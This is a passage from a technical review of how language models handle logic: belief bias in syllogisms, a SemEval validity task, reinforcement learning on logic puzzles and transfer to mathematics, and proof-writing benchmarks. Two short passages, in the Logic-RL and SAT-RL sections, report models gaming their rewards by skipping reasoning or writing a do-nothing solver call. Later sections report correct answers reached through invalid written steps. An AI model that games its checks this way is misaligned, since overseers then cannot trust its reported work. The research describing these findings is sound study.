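Lampinen and colleagues wrote new syllogisms, so that the models couldn't have seen them in training, and gave them to five language models and several hundred people. They filled each logical form with terms that made the conclusion believable, unbelievable or meaningless. The models had to answer without writing out steps. The main effect of a believable conclusion was to make every model, like the people, more likely to call an argument valid. Most of the models' answers, like the people's, depended more on the logic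 when the conclusion was unbelievable, but Chinchilla and the smaller PaLM 2 model answered mainly by content.

Models also tended to do worse on the individual syllogisms that people got wrong, even among problems with the same validity and believability. Showing the models some solved examples improved accuracy slightly but didn't remove the bias toward believable conclusions.

The comparison with people differs on the Wason selection task, a puzzle about if-then rules. Four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and the rule is that a card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other. Testing the rule requires turning over the D and the 7, but most people choose the D and the 3. Even mathematicians are right less than half the time on arbitrary rules like this one, according to an earlier study that Lampinen and colleagues cite. People do much better when the rule is familiar, such as that anyone drinking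 alcohol must be at least 21. In Lampinen and colleagues' version, participants had to choose exactly two cards and did no better than chance overall. The slowest 15%, who took more than 80 seconds, beat chance on realistic rules but not on arbitrary ones. The models were generally more accurate than the people, and most also did clearly better on realistic rules.

### Errors that belief can't explain

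In *A Systematic Comparison of Syllogistic Reasoning in Humans and Language Models*, Eisape, Tessler and colleagues (2023) used unrelated groups such as hunters, analysts and swimmers to keep belief out of the comparison. Two premises can be combined in 64 ways, and 27 of these have a valid conclusion about the two groups that don't appear together in a premise. On those 27, people chose a valid conclusion about half the time, and the best PaLM 2 model about 75% of the time.

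Eisape and colleagues conclude that the larger models are more logical than people, but this depends on leaving out the other 37 combinations, where the right answer is "nothing follows". The models almost never gave that answer, so the best one was right on only about 32% of all 64 combinations. People would match that if they recognised 18% of the cases where nothing follows. The prompt was partly responsible, since Eisape and colleagues describe another way of asking that does elicit the answer. The models could also write at most 75 tokens, which left little room to check a conclusion.

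Some of the models' errors were the same as people's. Given that no artists are bakers and all bakers are chemists, most people conclude that no artists are chemists. That doesn't follow, because some of the chemists who don't bake may be artists. The valid conclusion is that some chemists are not artists, namely the bakers, but people gave this answer only 3% of the time. The PaLM 2 models also tended to be confidently wrong on this syllogism. Nobody has strong beliefs about whether artists are chemists, so belief bias can't be the cause. A reasoner that just carried over the "no" from the first premise would make this mistake.

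The same example shows that validity depends partly on a convention. If there are no bakers, both premises are true whatever the artists and chemists are like, so nothing follows about either group. Traditional logic assumes that every group has at least one member, but modern logic doesn't. Nine of the 24 traditionally valid forms of syllogism need this assumption. If the instructions don't state it, a model that calls one of these nine invalid may be applying modern logic correctly.

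### Reasoning models and belief

*Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) tested 14 more recent models on congruent syllogisms, where belief favours the right answer, and incongruent ones, where it favours the wrong one. Twelve did better on the congruent problems, and the average gap was 10.8 points.

A simple model of guessing makes the gaps easier to interpret. Suppose a language model answers by logic in a share $l$ of cases, by believability in a share $b$, and by coin flip in the rest. Its accuracy on congruent problems, $C$, and on incongruent ones, $I$, is then

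$$C = l + b + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-l-b), \qquad I = l + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-l-b),$$

so $b = C - I$ and $l = C + I - 1$. The last two columns of the table apply this to some of the results. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Congruent | Incongruent | Implied logic ($l$) | Implied belief ($b$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 82.0 | 35.2 | 17.2 | 46.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 85.3 | 53.6 | 38.9 | 31.6 |
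| Qwen3-Next 80B Thinking | 86.3 | 58.3 | 44.6 | 28.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 99.7 | 91.8 | 91.5 | 7.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100.0 | 98.6 | 98.6 | 1.4 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 99.2 | 98.4 | 97.6 | 0.8 |

The smallest Llama model in the table got most of the incongruent problems wrong, so its answers followed belief more often than logic. Among the reasoning models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-OSS-20B showed almost no bias, but Qwen3-Next Thinking had a gap of 28 points. Writing out steps is evidently not enough to prevent the bias. *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise reports that models prompted to reason step by step often showed the same bias as when they answered directly, because the written steps justified whatever conclusion was plausible.

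Belief bias also seems fairly separate from skill at long deductions. A Qwen3-Next model of the same size was the best of four models on the contradictory 2-SAT loops described earlier, while a larger GPT-OSS model wrongly labeled many of those loops satisfiable. We therefore can't infer much about how a model will do on longer arguments from a near-perfect score on two-premise ones.

### A contest to separate form from content

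In 2026, SemEval, a yearly series of shared tests for language software, included a task on judging whether syllogisms are valid, regardless of plausibility. In one training example, the premises are that not all canines are fish and that no fish are mammals. The conclusion, that every canine is a mammal, is true but doesn't follow from them. The 960 training problems were evenly divided among the four combinations of valid or invalid and believable or unbelievable.

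The organisers measured a "content effect", which averages the differences in accuracy between these groups. Akinfaderin and Diallo (2026), in *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11*, give the formula for the final score:

$$\frac{\text{accuracy}}{1+\ln(1+\text{content effect})}.$$

The score is very sensitive to where the mistakes fall. On a test of 200 problems divided like the training set, a single mistake would give a content effect of 1 and lower the score from 100 to about 59, but four mistakes, one in each group, would leave it at 98. *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) also warns that the measure can penalise accurate systems too heavily when the test is small.

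Fu, He and colleagues (2026) got a perfect score with a system that used a language model and fixed text patterns to extract each argument's form, then looked the form up in a table of the 24 valid ones. The language model only helped extract the form, so the score is not evidence that it can judge validity.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 7 billion weights, to judge the arguments itself. They added copies of the training problems with abstract placeholders in place of the real terms. The model scored 96.34%, with a content effect of 2.15 points. Its final score was only 44.86, but the two separate figures are more informative. They show that a fairly small network can learn to judge these arguments with little influence from belief.

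### Two readings of belief bias

SemEval's organisers take belief bias as a sign that formal reasoning in language models is inseparable from the knowledge they absorb in training. A valid form stays valid whatever terms fill it, so on this reading a model whose answer changes with the terms hasn't learned the form. Lampinen and colleagues object that this standard would also count against people, who are capable of logic but reason better about familiar things. They suggest that abstract reasoning may come in degrees and depend on content in both people and models. If so, a model could have learned the rule but apply it unreliably when it conflicts with a plausible answer.

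The comparison with people supports the second reading less than it may seem to. People can show belief bias and still have some logical ability, but those who accepted 90% of the invalid arguments may not have known the rule either. A model could also have picked up the bias by copying mistakes in human writing, which Lampinen and colleagues consider possible. They also consider it possible that a model learns to expect believable conclusions as a shortcut for predicting text, since most sentences in ordinary text are believable.

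We have better evidence that a person knows a rule if they apply it when they take more time or have a reason to ignore the content. Some models pass a similar test. On the simple comparisons, Chinchilla went from strongly biased answers to almost perfect ones when given a few solved examples. So few examples are unlikely to have taught it what "bigger" means, so it probably had the rule already and needed prompting to use it. This argument is weaker for syllogisms, where examples helped much less.

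Nonsense words help separate the two readings, because belief can't help or hinder a model judging a sentence like "All feps are kleegs." A model that has learned the form, but in which belief sometimes overrides it, should judge nonsense arguments well, while one that relies on belief alone should do no better than chance. In Lampinen and colleagues' experiment, the PaLM 2 models still distinguished valid from invalid arguments fairly well, which fits the reading that they had learned the form. GPT-3.5 and Chinchilla tended to call every nonsense argument valid, so there is little sign that they had learned the form and belief was overriding it.

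A low score on nonsense has other possible causes, though. Random strings are hard to read and to keep apart, which may be why Claude Opus 4.1 did so much worse in Roy and colleagues' test when they replaced the adjectives. *Logical Judgments Under Pressure* (2026) allows a finer comparison by writing the same form with meaningful words, repeated words, single letters or random strings. If a model does well with letters and badly with random strings, the strings are the problem, not the logic. (Tests of written proofs sometimes use fictional worlds for the same purpose.)

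A high score on nonsense shows that a model responds to the form of the argument, but it doesn't show how the model decides which forms are valid. There are only 256 forms of syllogism, and a network could easily memorise which 24 are valid. Li and colleagues' model may have done this, since 960 training problems are enough to show each valid form many times. Memorising is much harder with longer arguments, because the number of forms multiplies with each added premise.

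## Reinforcement learning on logic puzzles: what transfers

Most of the networks trained in the experiments above learned by imitation. They saw problems with the right answers, sometimes with worked steps, and training made them more likely to produce the same text. Reasoning models such as DeepSeek R1 got much of their skill from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model writes several attempts at each problem, a program checks the final answers, and training makes successful attempts more likely and failed ones less likely. Nobody has to write out a solution, so the model can find its own method or shortcut.

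A higher score on the puzzles used in training could come from learning logical principles or from learning shortcuts. Shortcuts are less likely to work on a different kind of puzzle, which obeys the same logic but has different wording and statistical features. Transfer is therefore a better test of whether the model has learned principles, although scores on the new puzzles can also rise because the model has learned to write longer answers or to put them where the checker reads them.

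### Recall and reasoning on the same puzzles

In a knights-and-knaves puzzle, each person is either a knight, who always tells the truth, or a knave, who always lies. Suppose Zoey says that Oliver is not a knight, and Oliver says that he is a knight if and only if Zoey is a knave. If Oliver is a knight, his statement is true, so Zoey is a knave. If he is a knave, his statement is false, so exactly one of its halves is true. "Oliver is a knight" is false, so "Zoey is a knave" is true. Zoey is a knave either way, so her statement is false, and Oliver is a knight.

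A knights-and-knaves puzzle is a satisfiability problem. Each person must be a knight exactly when their statement is true, and the solution is the assignment of roles that meets this condition for everyone.

Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning*, used such puzzles to separate recall from reasoning. They used supervised training, not reinforcement learning, to train Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o mini on up to 1,000 puzzles of a given size, from two to eight people. They then altered the training puzzles slightly, for example by having Zoey say instead that she or Oliver is a knight. She is still a knave, so neither of them is a knight, and a model that repeats the old answer gets Oliver wrong.

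Their memorisation score is the share of puzzles that the model solves in the original form but not in the altered one:

$$\text{accuracy} \times (1 - \text{consistency}) = \frac{\text{solved} - \text{solved in both forms}}{\text{total}}.$$

Consistency is the share of solved puzzles that the model still solves after the change. If a model solves 90 of 100 puzzles, and still solves 54 of those after the change, its consistency is 0.6 and its score is 0.36.

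On eight-person training puzzles, the score was about 0.5, which is too high for unreliable reasoning alone to explain. If a model has the same chance $p$ of solving a puzzle in either form, independently, the expected score is $p(1-p)$, which is never more than 0.25. So unless the altered puzzles were much harder, the models must have recalled many answers.

The models scored almost zero when the puzzle redefined knights as liars and knaves as truth-tellers. This is weaker evidence that they had memorised puzzles, because a model could ignore the new definitions and reason correctly from the usual ones.

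Recall did not replace reasoning, though. As training went on, the memorisation score rose, but so did accuracy on new puzzles, and the models failed a smaller share of their solved puzzles when those puzzles were changed. These trends are compatible because the score multiplies that share by accuracy on the training puzzles. Suppose a model first solves 40% of its training puzzles and fails 70% of those after a change, and later solves all of them and fails 50% after a change. Its memorisation score rises from 0.28 to 0.5, and the share of puzzles it solves in both original and changed form rises from 12% to 50%.

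After training on 10,000 eight-person puzzles with answers but no worked steps, GPT-4o mini solved 52% of new puzzles of the same size, up from almost none. Neither memorization nor luck explains this, because there are about $10^{24}$ such puzzles and a random guess has a 1 in 256 chance of being right. Training on puzzles of one size also generally helped with other sizes.

Llama improved even when every training answer was wrong, which is harder to interpret. Xie, Huang and colleagues had made the wrong answers by changing the roles of a random number of people, and they suggest that Llama learned from the roles that were still correct. But if every number from one to five was equally likely, 60% of the roles in the five-person answers were wrong on average. Llama may have learned only the form of an answer. GPT-4o mini did not improve on five-person puzzles when all the training answers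 were wrong.

### From puzzles to competition mathematics

In *Logic-RL*, another team (Xie, Gao and colleagues, 2025) used reinforcement learning on the same kind of puzzle. They trained a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion weights on fewer than 5,000 puzzles about three to seven people. The model gained 2 points for a fully correct answer, lost 1.5 for a wrong one, and gained or lost another point for its format. Under early versions of the format rule, the model got rewards even when it skipped the reasoning or just repeated the question, so the team made the rule stricter.

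Average accuracy rose from 19% to 89%. On eight-person puzzles, larger than any in training, it rose from 1% to 67%. The model also improved on two American mathematics competitions, by 125% on AIME and 38% on AMC. These gains are relative, so a rise from 4% to 9% would count as 125%. Xie, Gao and colleagues conclude that the model developed abstract ways of solving problems.

They also compared reinforcement learning with supervised training on the model's own correct answers. Reinforcement learning gave higher accuracy on new puzzles with little or no rise in the memorisation score. But they chose the shortest correct answers for the supervised training, which may have taught that model to reason less.

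*When Domains Interact* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes the result in mathematics easier to judge. The researchers trained a Qwen3 model with 4 billion weights on 5,000 problems from one field at a time and tested it on every field. Their "mixed puzzles" come from Enigmata, a collection of 36 puzzle types. The table shows percentage accuracy before and after training.

| Trained on | Mathematics (MATH-500) | Knights and knaves | Mixed puzzles |
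|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 40.6 → 66.3 | 21.3 → 30.3 | 2.1 → 5.9 |
| Science | 41.8 → 62.6 | 22.3 → 25.9 | 1.5 → 3.9 |
| Knights and knaves | 36.4 → 60.6 | 21.1 → 97.7 | 2.8 → 6.2 |
| Mixed puzzles | 40.2 → 58.4 | 20.1 → 32.9 | 2.3 → 29.0 |

Training on knights-and-knaves puzzles improved the model's performance in mathematics almost as much as training on mathematics did, but it hardly helped with other puzzles. If the model had learned general principles of deduction, we would expect it to improve at least as much on those puzzles as in mathematics. Yang and colleagues suspect that the model had seen a lot of mathematics before this training, and that training in almost any field helped it use this knowledge.

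Experiments with random rewards support this explanation. According to the review *Checking the Checkers* (2026), rewarding Qwen2.5-Math-7B at random raised its MATH-500 score by 21.4 points, while rewarding correct answers raised it by 29.1. The cause is disputed. One possibility is that the model had already seen the test, since it could complete 54.6% of the problems when given the first 60% of their text, while Llama 3.1 8B could complete only 3.8%. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) also found that random rewards helped this Qwen model but did little for a Llama model or made it worse.

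But memorised test problems can't be the whole explanation. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained an OLMo 2 model on strings of random tokens preceded by an instruction to solve a mathematics problem, again with random rewards. The model's accuracy on held-out problems rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. The training contained no logic or mathematics, so a large gain in mathematics after training on puzzles is weak evidence that the puzzles taught the model anything it could reuse.

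Gains on multiple-choice tests can also come from learning the answer format. Lyu (2026), in *Same Answer, New Box*, rescored the answers that four 7-billion-weight models gave before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics. The usual scoring programs look first for an answer in a particular box, and training had taught the models to use it. When Lyu counted any clearly stated answer, 82% of the gain on multiple-choice tests outside mathematics disappeared. For a 32-billion-weight model trained with another method, almost none of the gain disappeared. Format may also explain why knights-and-knaves training raised the score of Yang and colleagues' model on GPQA, a science test with four options per question, from 8.1% to 21.5%. Both scores are below the 25% expected from guessing.

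### Transfer with a solver's help

Sun and Meel report much better transfer to the Enigmata puzzles, but their method, SAT-RL, trains a model to translate a puzzle into a program that calls a conventional solver to do the deduction. They first trained Qwen3.5-9B to imitate 1,260 worked examples from 16 families of problems, then used reinforcement learning on 1,575 SATBench puzzles, the stories described earlier, which have up to 50 conditions. The model received 1 point for a correct answer and another if its formula was logically equivalent to the one underlying the story.

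Without the reward for an equivalent formula, the model sometimes earned the small reward for using a solver by writing a program that only loaded the solver and printed a message.

Accuracy on 1,901 Enigmata puzzles rose from 33.9% to 59.9%. The table shows the results by category. "Tools only" is a version that could also run programs but got no extra reward for using logic solvers or for correct formulas.

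| Category | Examples | Before (%) | Tools only (%) | SAT-RL (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptography | Two kinds of cipher problem | 15.0 | 77.5 | 100.0 |
| Logic | Knights and knaves, zebra puzzles | 45.0 | 83.3 | 82.8 |
| Arithmetic | The 24 game | 70.0 | 92.5 | 100.0 |
| Sequential | Sliding-tile puzzles | 18.4 | 22.9 | 46.0 |
| Graph | Mazes, Hamiltonian paths | 37.3 | 55.9 | 59.5 |
| Search | Minesweeper, tic-tac-toe | 23.8 | 41.6 | 45.6 |
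| Grid | Sudoku, magic squares | 42.7 | 38.6 | 53.4 |

The logic category is most like SATBench, because its problems consist mainly of conditions stated in words. It gained 38 points, but the version with only tools did equally well. A third of the grid category's puzzles are Sudoku or magic squares, which were also in the worked examples, yet this category gained the least. Cryptography is among the categories least like SATBench and gained the most, 85 points.

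Resemblance to the training problems therefore doesn't explain the pattern well. The pattern may depend more on how easily a short program can solve the puzzle. Some of the gain may also come from learning the answer format, since the untrained model usually failed to give a readable answer on SATBench. The skills that transferred seem to be mainly writing programs and stating constraints, which are useful but don't show that the network can carry out the deductions.

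On AIME 2025, accuracy rose only from 86.7% to 88.3%, or from 208 to 212 correct answers in 240 attempts. The model had little room to improve. It solved 28 of the 30 problems at least once both before and after training.

### When reward alone leads to step-by-step reasoning

Rewarding only final answers doesn't indicate which steps were good, so it isn't obvious why it should teach a model to reason in steps. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* proves that it can, for a simplified one-layer transformer and a simple task. The input describes two separate chains of $n$ points each, in scrambled order, and gives a starting point on one of them. The model writes one point after another until it reaches the end of either chain, and gets a reward if that is the end of the chain containing the starting point.

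The result depends on how many training problems start near the end. If $Q(k)$ is the probability that a problem starts at the $k$th point of its chain, the "simplicity mass" within $s$ steps is

$$\sum_{k=n-s}^{n-1} Q(k),$$

the probability that the answer is at most $s$ steps away. If this is a positive number $c$ for some fixed $s$, the model learns to step forward along the chain almost every time. The training time needed grows at most in proportion to $n^2/c$. (The proof also requires the remaining problems to be long, but experiments suggest that this is unnecessary.) The learned behaviour works for any distribution of starting points, a guarantee that no experiment with a handful of generators can give.

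If instead every training problem is longer than some fixed fraction of $n$, the model's behaviour barely changes until the training time is exponential in $n$. This is because an untrained model sometimes jumps to another part of the input. On a long chain, it almost always jumps before reaching an end and is then equally likely to finish at either end, so the reward is nearly random. On a short chain, stepping forward often leads straight to the right end, so the reward reinforces stepping forward.

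The paper tested the prediction on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, using systems of equations in which each variable depends on others. When trained only on problems of difficulty 15, the model solved 52.9% of new ones. With an even mix of difficulties from 1 to 15, it solved 96.2%. With a mix from 1 to 10, it solved 91.6% of the difficulty-15 problems, although it had never trained on any that hard. Training only on very simple problems also failed.

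Schlegel and colleagues' networks had a different problem. After supervised training on long proofs, they did well on those but badly on short ones. Supervised training provides the right answer however hard the problem is, but reinforcement learning needs the model to already produce correct attempts often enough. The theorem even assumes that, before training begins, the model is more likely to step forward than backward.

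### New abilities or more reliable old ones?

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) base an objection on this dependence on what a model can already do. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, they argue that reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to produce solutions it could already find, without adding new ones. They measure this with pass@$k$, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success is $1-(1-p)^k$.

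Suppose a model solves one problem 30% of the time and another 1%. After training, it solves the first 90% of the time and never solves the second. Its average score on a single attempt rises from 15.5% to 45%, but its pass@256 falls from about 96% to 50%.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems that include images. Trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the original models overtook them with tens or hundreds. On one mathematics test, an original model with 32 billion weights was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. The original models' extra correct answers don't seem to be lucky guesses. The researchers read the original model's solutions to the 25 hardest grade-school problems it solved, and for 24 of those problems they found at least one solution with valid reasoning. Training on a stronger model's written solutions, by contrast,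 raised the score at every number of attempts.

The measure would work badly for many logic tests. In 256 attempts, a model that guesses at random will almost certainly answer a yes-or-no question correctly at least once, and it has about a 63% chance of solving an eight-person knights-and-knaves puzzle at least once.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) reply in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* that a falling pass@256 doesn't show that a model learned nothing new. If a model solves a problem once in eight attempts, its estimated pass@256 on that problem is already almost 100%. Further training on the problem can't raise that figure, but it can make the model's answers less varied and so lower pass@256 on other problems. When the researchers trained a model only on problems it had failed in all eight attempts, its pass@256 on difficult tests rose above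 the original model's.

They also found that, after ordinary training, the model could solve some problems that the original model had failed in all 256 attempts, although it lost the ability to solve a larger number. But a model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts on average has a 77% chance of failing all 256. Some of these gains could therefore be rare abilities that training made more reliable, as Yue and colleagues would say. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) raised both pass@1 and pass@256, but it used guidance from a teacher, and Yue and colleagues already accept that such guidance can add abilities.

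Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues (2026) give the reply closest to logic in *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*. They point out that *Logic-RL*'s single-attempt scores can't settle this question. They trained a 7-billion-weight OLMo 3 model only on grid puzzles and gave it 32 attempts at each of 100 hard mathematics problems. It solved 16 before training, 23 after imitating a stronger model's puzzle solutions, and 29 after ordinary reinforcement learning. It solved 36 when the training also rewarded unusual correct solutions.

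Only the gains after the imitation stage are evidence against the objection, and the original model might catch up if given more than 32 attempts. Ordinary reinforcement learning also made tentative guesses 70% less common and backtracking 80% less common in the model's written solutions to the mathematics problems. This is a drawback because these habits are the most important ones for solving satisfiability problems that require search.

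Evidence from inside the networks is also mixed, and so far it concerns only mathematics. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) found 13 internal features that were linked to reasoning and appeared only during reinforcement learning. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concludes that training changed which answers a model gives without changing how it represents arithmetic errors.

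For long deductions, the distinction between improving reliability and adding a new ability may matter less than researchers in this dispute suggest. Suppose a model gets each step right 60% of the time. It will complete a 20-step deduction about once in 27,000 attempts, so even 256 attempts would almost never include a success. If training raises its accuracy per step to 99%, it will complete 82% of such deductions. The model can then solve problems that were practically out of reach, without having learned any new kind of step.

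## Proofs and written reasoning that can be checked step by step

A model that guesses gets about half of yes-or-no questions right but almost never produces a valid proof. In the problem about Alice, the shortest proof that she is trusted applies rules 1, 2, 3 and 5 in that order. Someone who picked one of the six rules at random four times would have a 1 in 1,296 chance of getting this sequence. Counting the rules may suggest that the answer is yes, but it doesn't show which rules to use.

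A proof also lets a program find the first step that doesn't follow, such as R1's misreading of a clause in its failed search. But even a valid proof doesn't show how the model arrived at it. The model may have seen the proof in training, or it may have reached the answer some other way and then written steps to fit. A proof also settles only one problem. To show that a conclusion doesn't follow, a model needs a counterexample instead.

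### Valid steps that led nowhere

*Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners* (Saparov and He, 2022) tested OpenAI's GPT-3 and InstructGPT on short proofs about kinds of creature. In one problem, Fae is a cat, cats are carnivores, carnivores are mammals, and carnivores are not herbivorous. The model has to say whether "Fae is not herbivorous" is true and write out its reasoning. Most problems needed several steps, all of the same type, such as concluding "Fae is a carnivore" from "Fae is a cat" and "cats are carnivores". One version used made-up words such as "wumpus" to stop the models from relying on knowledge of real animals. A program translated each sentence of the answer into logical notation and checked whether it followed from earlier ones.

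Only the largest model did better than chance. On five-step problems with made-up words, about 93% of its steps were valid and about 6% were invalid. (The published percentages add up to 101.5%, so they can't all be exact.) But its accuracy on these problems fell to chance when the sentences appeared in the reverse of the order the proof uses them.

The first mistake in a failed proof was usually a valid step that didn't help prove the conclusion. For example, after establishing that Fae is a carnivore, the model might conclude that she is a mammal. The longer it continued from there, the less likely it was to return to the proof.

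Forward chaining would not fail in this way. It would also derive that Fae is a mammal, but it would then apply every other rule, including the one about herbivores. The model followed a single path and often failed to return to the point where it could have applied a different rule. It could carry out single steps but had no reliable procedure for combining them.

With real animals and true premises, the model did much better, and its accuracy didn't drop between three and five steps. It probably skipped some steps by using facts learned in training, so these proofs are weaker evidence of deduction.

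Saparov and He also compared the share of correct answers with the share of correct proofs across 48 experiments. The two matched fairly well, but only under their most lenient standard, which accepts a proof if some chain of valid steps leads to the conclusion, even if the text also contains invalid steps. They conclude that answer accuracy is a good measure of reasoning ability. However, they compared averages, which can match even if many correct answers come with faulty proofs.

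### A proof language that fits in a prompt

Newer models solve nearly all such problems, so *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) introduces a harder test, ProofGrid, and applies it to 24 models. In its 15 tasks, models write proofs, check them or fill in missing parts. Most of the proofs are in a small formal language that the prompt explains in full, so a model doesn't need to know a large system such as Lean.

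These proofs need more than forward chaining, because they use temporary assumptions and separate cases. Here is one of their examples, retold with guests from the embassy ball:

- Either Qatar stays away, or Romania comes if Peru doesn't.
- If Romania comes, then Peru comes and Qatar stays away.
- Qatar comes.

To prove that Peru comes, assume that it doesn't. The first premise gives two cases. In the first, Qatar stays away, which contradicts the third premise. In the second, Romania comes whenever Peru doesn't, so Romania comes. Then Peru comes too, which contradicts the assumption. Both cases are impossible, so Peru comes.

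The basic writing task has 400 problems, typically with three variables. The conclusion always follows, so a yes-or-no version would be useless. Arkoudas and Batzoglou scored the proofs with two checkers. The strict one accepts only perfect proofs. The lenient one repairs punctuation and overlooks small slips, such as naming the rule for the left half of an "and" when taking the right half. It still rejects any conclusion that doesn't follow.

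In the basic checking task, models judge 300 proofs, half of them correct. They get credit for rejecting a faulty proof only if they also identify its first error. The table shows some of the scores as percentages, with the yes-or-no score for comparison.

| Model | Writing, strict | Writing, lenient | Checking, yes or no | Checking, error identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 93 | 99 | 94 | 92 |
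| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92 | 99 | 97 | 94 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84 | 98 | 95 | 92 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60 | 94 | 94 | 90 |
| o3 | 53 | 80 | 92 | 82 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 21 | 60 | 82 | 73 |
| GPT-4o | 10 | 15 | 51 | 23 |

The lenient checker raised scores by 19 points on average, and by 34 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. On one problem, Gemini explained a correct proof in English but then misread how the formal language groups a long "and", so the strict checker rejected the proof. Arkoudas and Batzoglou note that anyone might make such errors in an unfamiliar language, but also that this language takes only a few pages to explain and the prompt included examples. The lenient score seems a fairer test of whether a model has learned logic, since the reasoning was sound. The strict score also measures how carefully a model follows new rules.

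The lenient checker still rejected proofs with deeper faults. The most clearly logical of these was using a statement that the proof had not established. Errors of logic made up a larger share of the remaining failures in stronger models. Claude Opus 4.5 had only about four remaining failures, and none began with a syntax error.

In the checking task, GPT-4o's score fell from 51% to 23% when it also had to identify the error, so on 28% of the proofs it gave the right verdict without identifying the error correctly. A model that accepted every proof without checking it would score 50% by either measure. GPT-4o's 23% is lower because it rejected many correct proofs.

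Arkoudas and Batzoglou also found that models often wrote an invalid step in a proof but rejected the same inference when asked about it separately. An invalid step therefore doesn't show that a model lacks the rule. The model may have learned the rule but fail to apply it in the middle of a longer task.

High scores on the basic tasks show that the best models can write valid proofs of a kind they are unlikely to have memorised. But the problems are small, and nine in ten have a known proof of at most 36 lines. On a harder writing task, o3 scored 22% and o4-mini 6%. Even the strongest models struggled to check proofs of several hundred lines with many nested assumptions, and none of the 24 models solved the hardest tasks.

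### Right answers after wrong steps

ProofGrid scores the proof itself. A reasoning model's chain of thought, by contrast, is only a means to an answer, and the answer can be right even if the steps are wrong. For instance, Pan and colleagues' networks often decided correctly whether a formula was satisfiable even when their search contained an invalid step.

Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, tested whether the content of the steps matters. They trained transformers from scratch to find paths through mazes. One group learned only from the solutions. A second also learned to write out a search by A*, a standard algorithm that explores the most promising cells first. A third saw the same searches, but swapped between mazes so that each search was unrelated to its maze.

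Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, ran a similar experiment on arithmetic word problems. They trained networks on problems with up to 15 operations. A program checked whether each written step used the right quantities and computed them correctly. The researchers also scrambled the words in the first part of each derivation and left the rest intact. The table shows the percentage of correct answers in both studies.

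| Written steps in training | Mazes | Arithmetic, 15 operations | 20 operations | 23 operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0 | 24.7 | 18.0 | 17.7 |
| Correct | 79.9 | 98.8 | 83.3 | 58.0 |
| Swapped between problems | 83.3 | 19.9 | 16.5 | 17.4 |
| First 10% of sentences scrambled | – | 98.5 | 83.9 | 60.1 |
| First 30% of sentences scrambled | – | 74.9 | 43.5 | 27.8 |

In the mazes, irrelevant searches helped as much as correct ones. Valmeekam and colleagues conclude that the benefit doesn't come from the meaning a reader would see in the steps. The network may use the extra passes through its layers for calculations that don't appear in the text. The maze searches run to thousands of tokens, so they provide many such passes.

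This explanation doesn't hold for the arithmetic results, where the content of the steps clearly mattered. Swapped derivations were no better than no derivations, and on problems with 15 or more operations both did far worse than correct ones. Always answering zero would score about 15%, because the arithmetic keeps only remainders after division by 23 and products are often zero.

Networks trained on lightly scrambled derivations answered as accurately as those trained on correct ones, though none of their derivations passed the checker. This result is easy to overinterpret, because the checker rejects a derivation if any part is unreadable, and about four fifths of the text was intact. The networks may have done the first steps internally and the rest in writing. Scrambling more of the text lowered accuracy sharply.

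*Position* (2025) lists other studies in which faulty steps helped. One trained Dualformer, a maze-solving network, on A* searches with some steps removed. Those searches were incomplete but still described the right maze, so this study is weaker evidence than the one with swapped searches.

Networks trained only on correct steps also wrote invalid ones, especially on harder problems. In Puduppully and colleagues' study, 0.5% of correct answers to problems with 15 operations came with an invalid derivation. With 23 operations, the figure was 31.6%, or 750 of 2,376 correct answers. Just over half of these 750 derivations looked fine on their own and had correct calculations, but most of those used a quantity that the problem didn't call for.

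Some of these errors are harmless, for example when the wrong quantity happens to have the same value as the right one. Luck probably doesn't explain all the harmless errors. Of the 2,470 problems with 23 operations on which the network got the derivation, the answer or both wrong, it still answered 30% correctly, about twice the rate for always answering zero.

Reinforcement learning can widen the gap between correct answers and valid reasoning, because it usually rewards only the final answer. After such training, one network studied by Valmeekam and colleagues improved from 56.2% to 89.1% on mazes of the kind it had trained on, but the share of its correct solutions that came with a valid search fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. In another network, trained on a different kind of maze, that share stayed near 98%.

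These were small networks trained on narrow tasks, and large reasoning models may behave differently. Still, the results weaken the common inferences that a correct answer means the steps before it are valid and that an invalid step means the network did no useful reasoning.

### A shortcut hidden in the steps

Even a network that is shown the correct steps to each answer can learn shortcuts, because the text of those steps can contain clues of its own. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, planted such clues on purpose. They trained small transformers to evaluate nested expressions such as add(square(double(2)), 1), keeping only the last digit of each result. The networks learned to write out the whole calculation.

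In one version, the network works out a value $z$ from a long expression and then computes the last digit of

$$z^4 + y.$$

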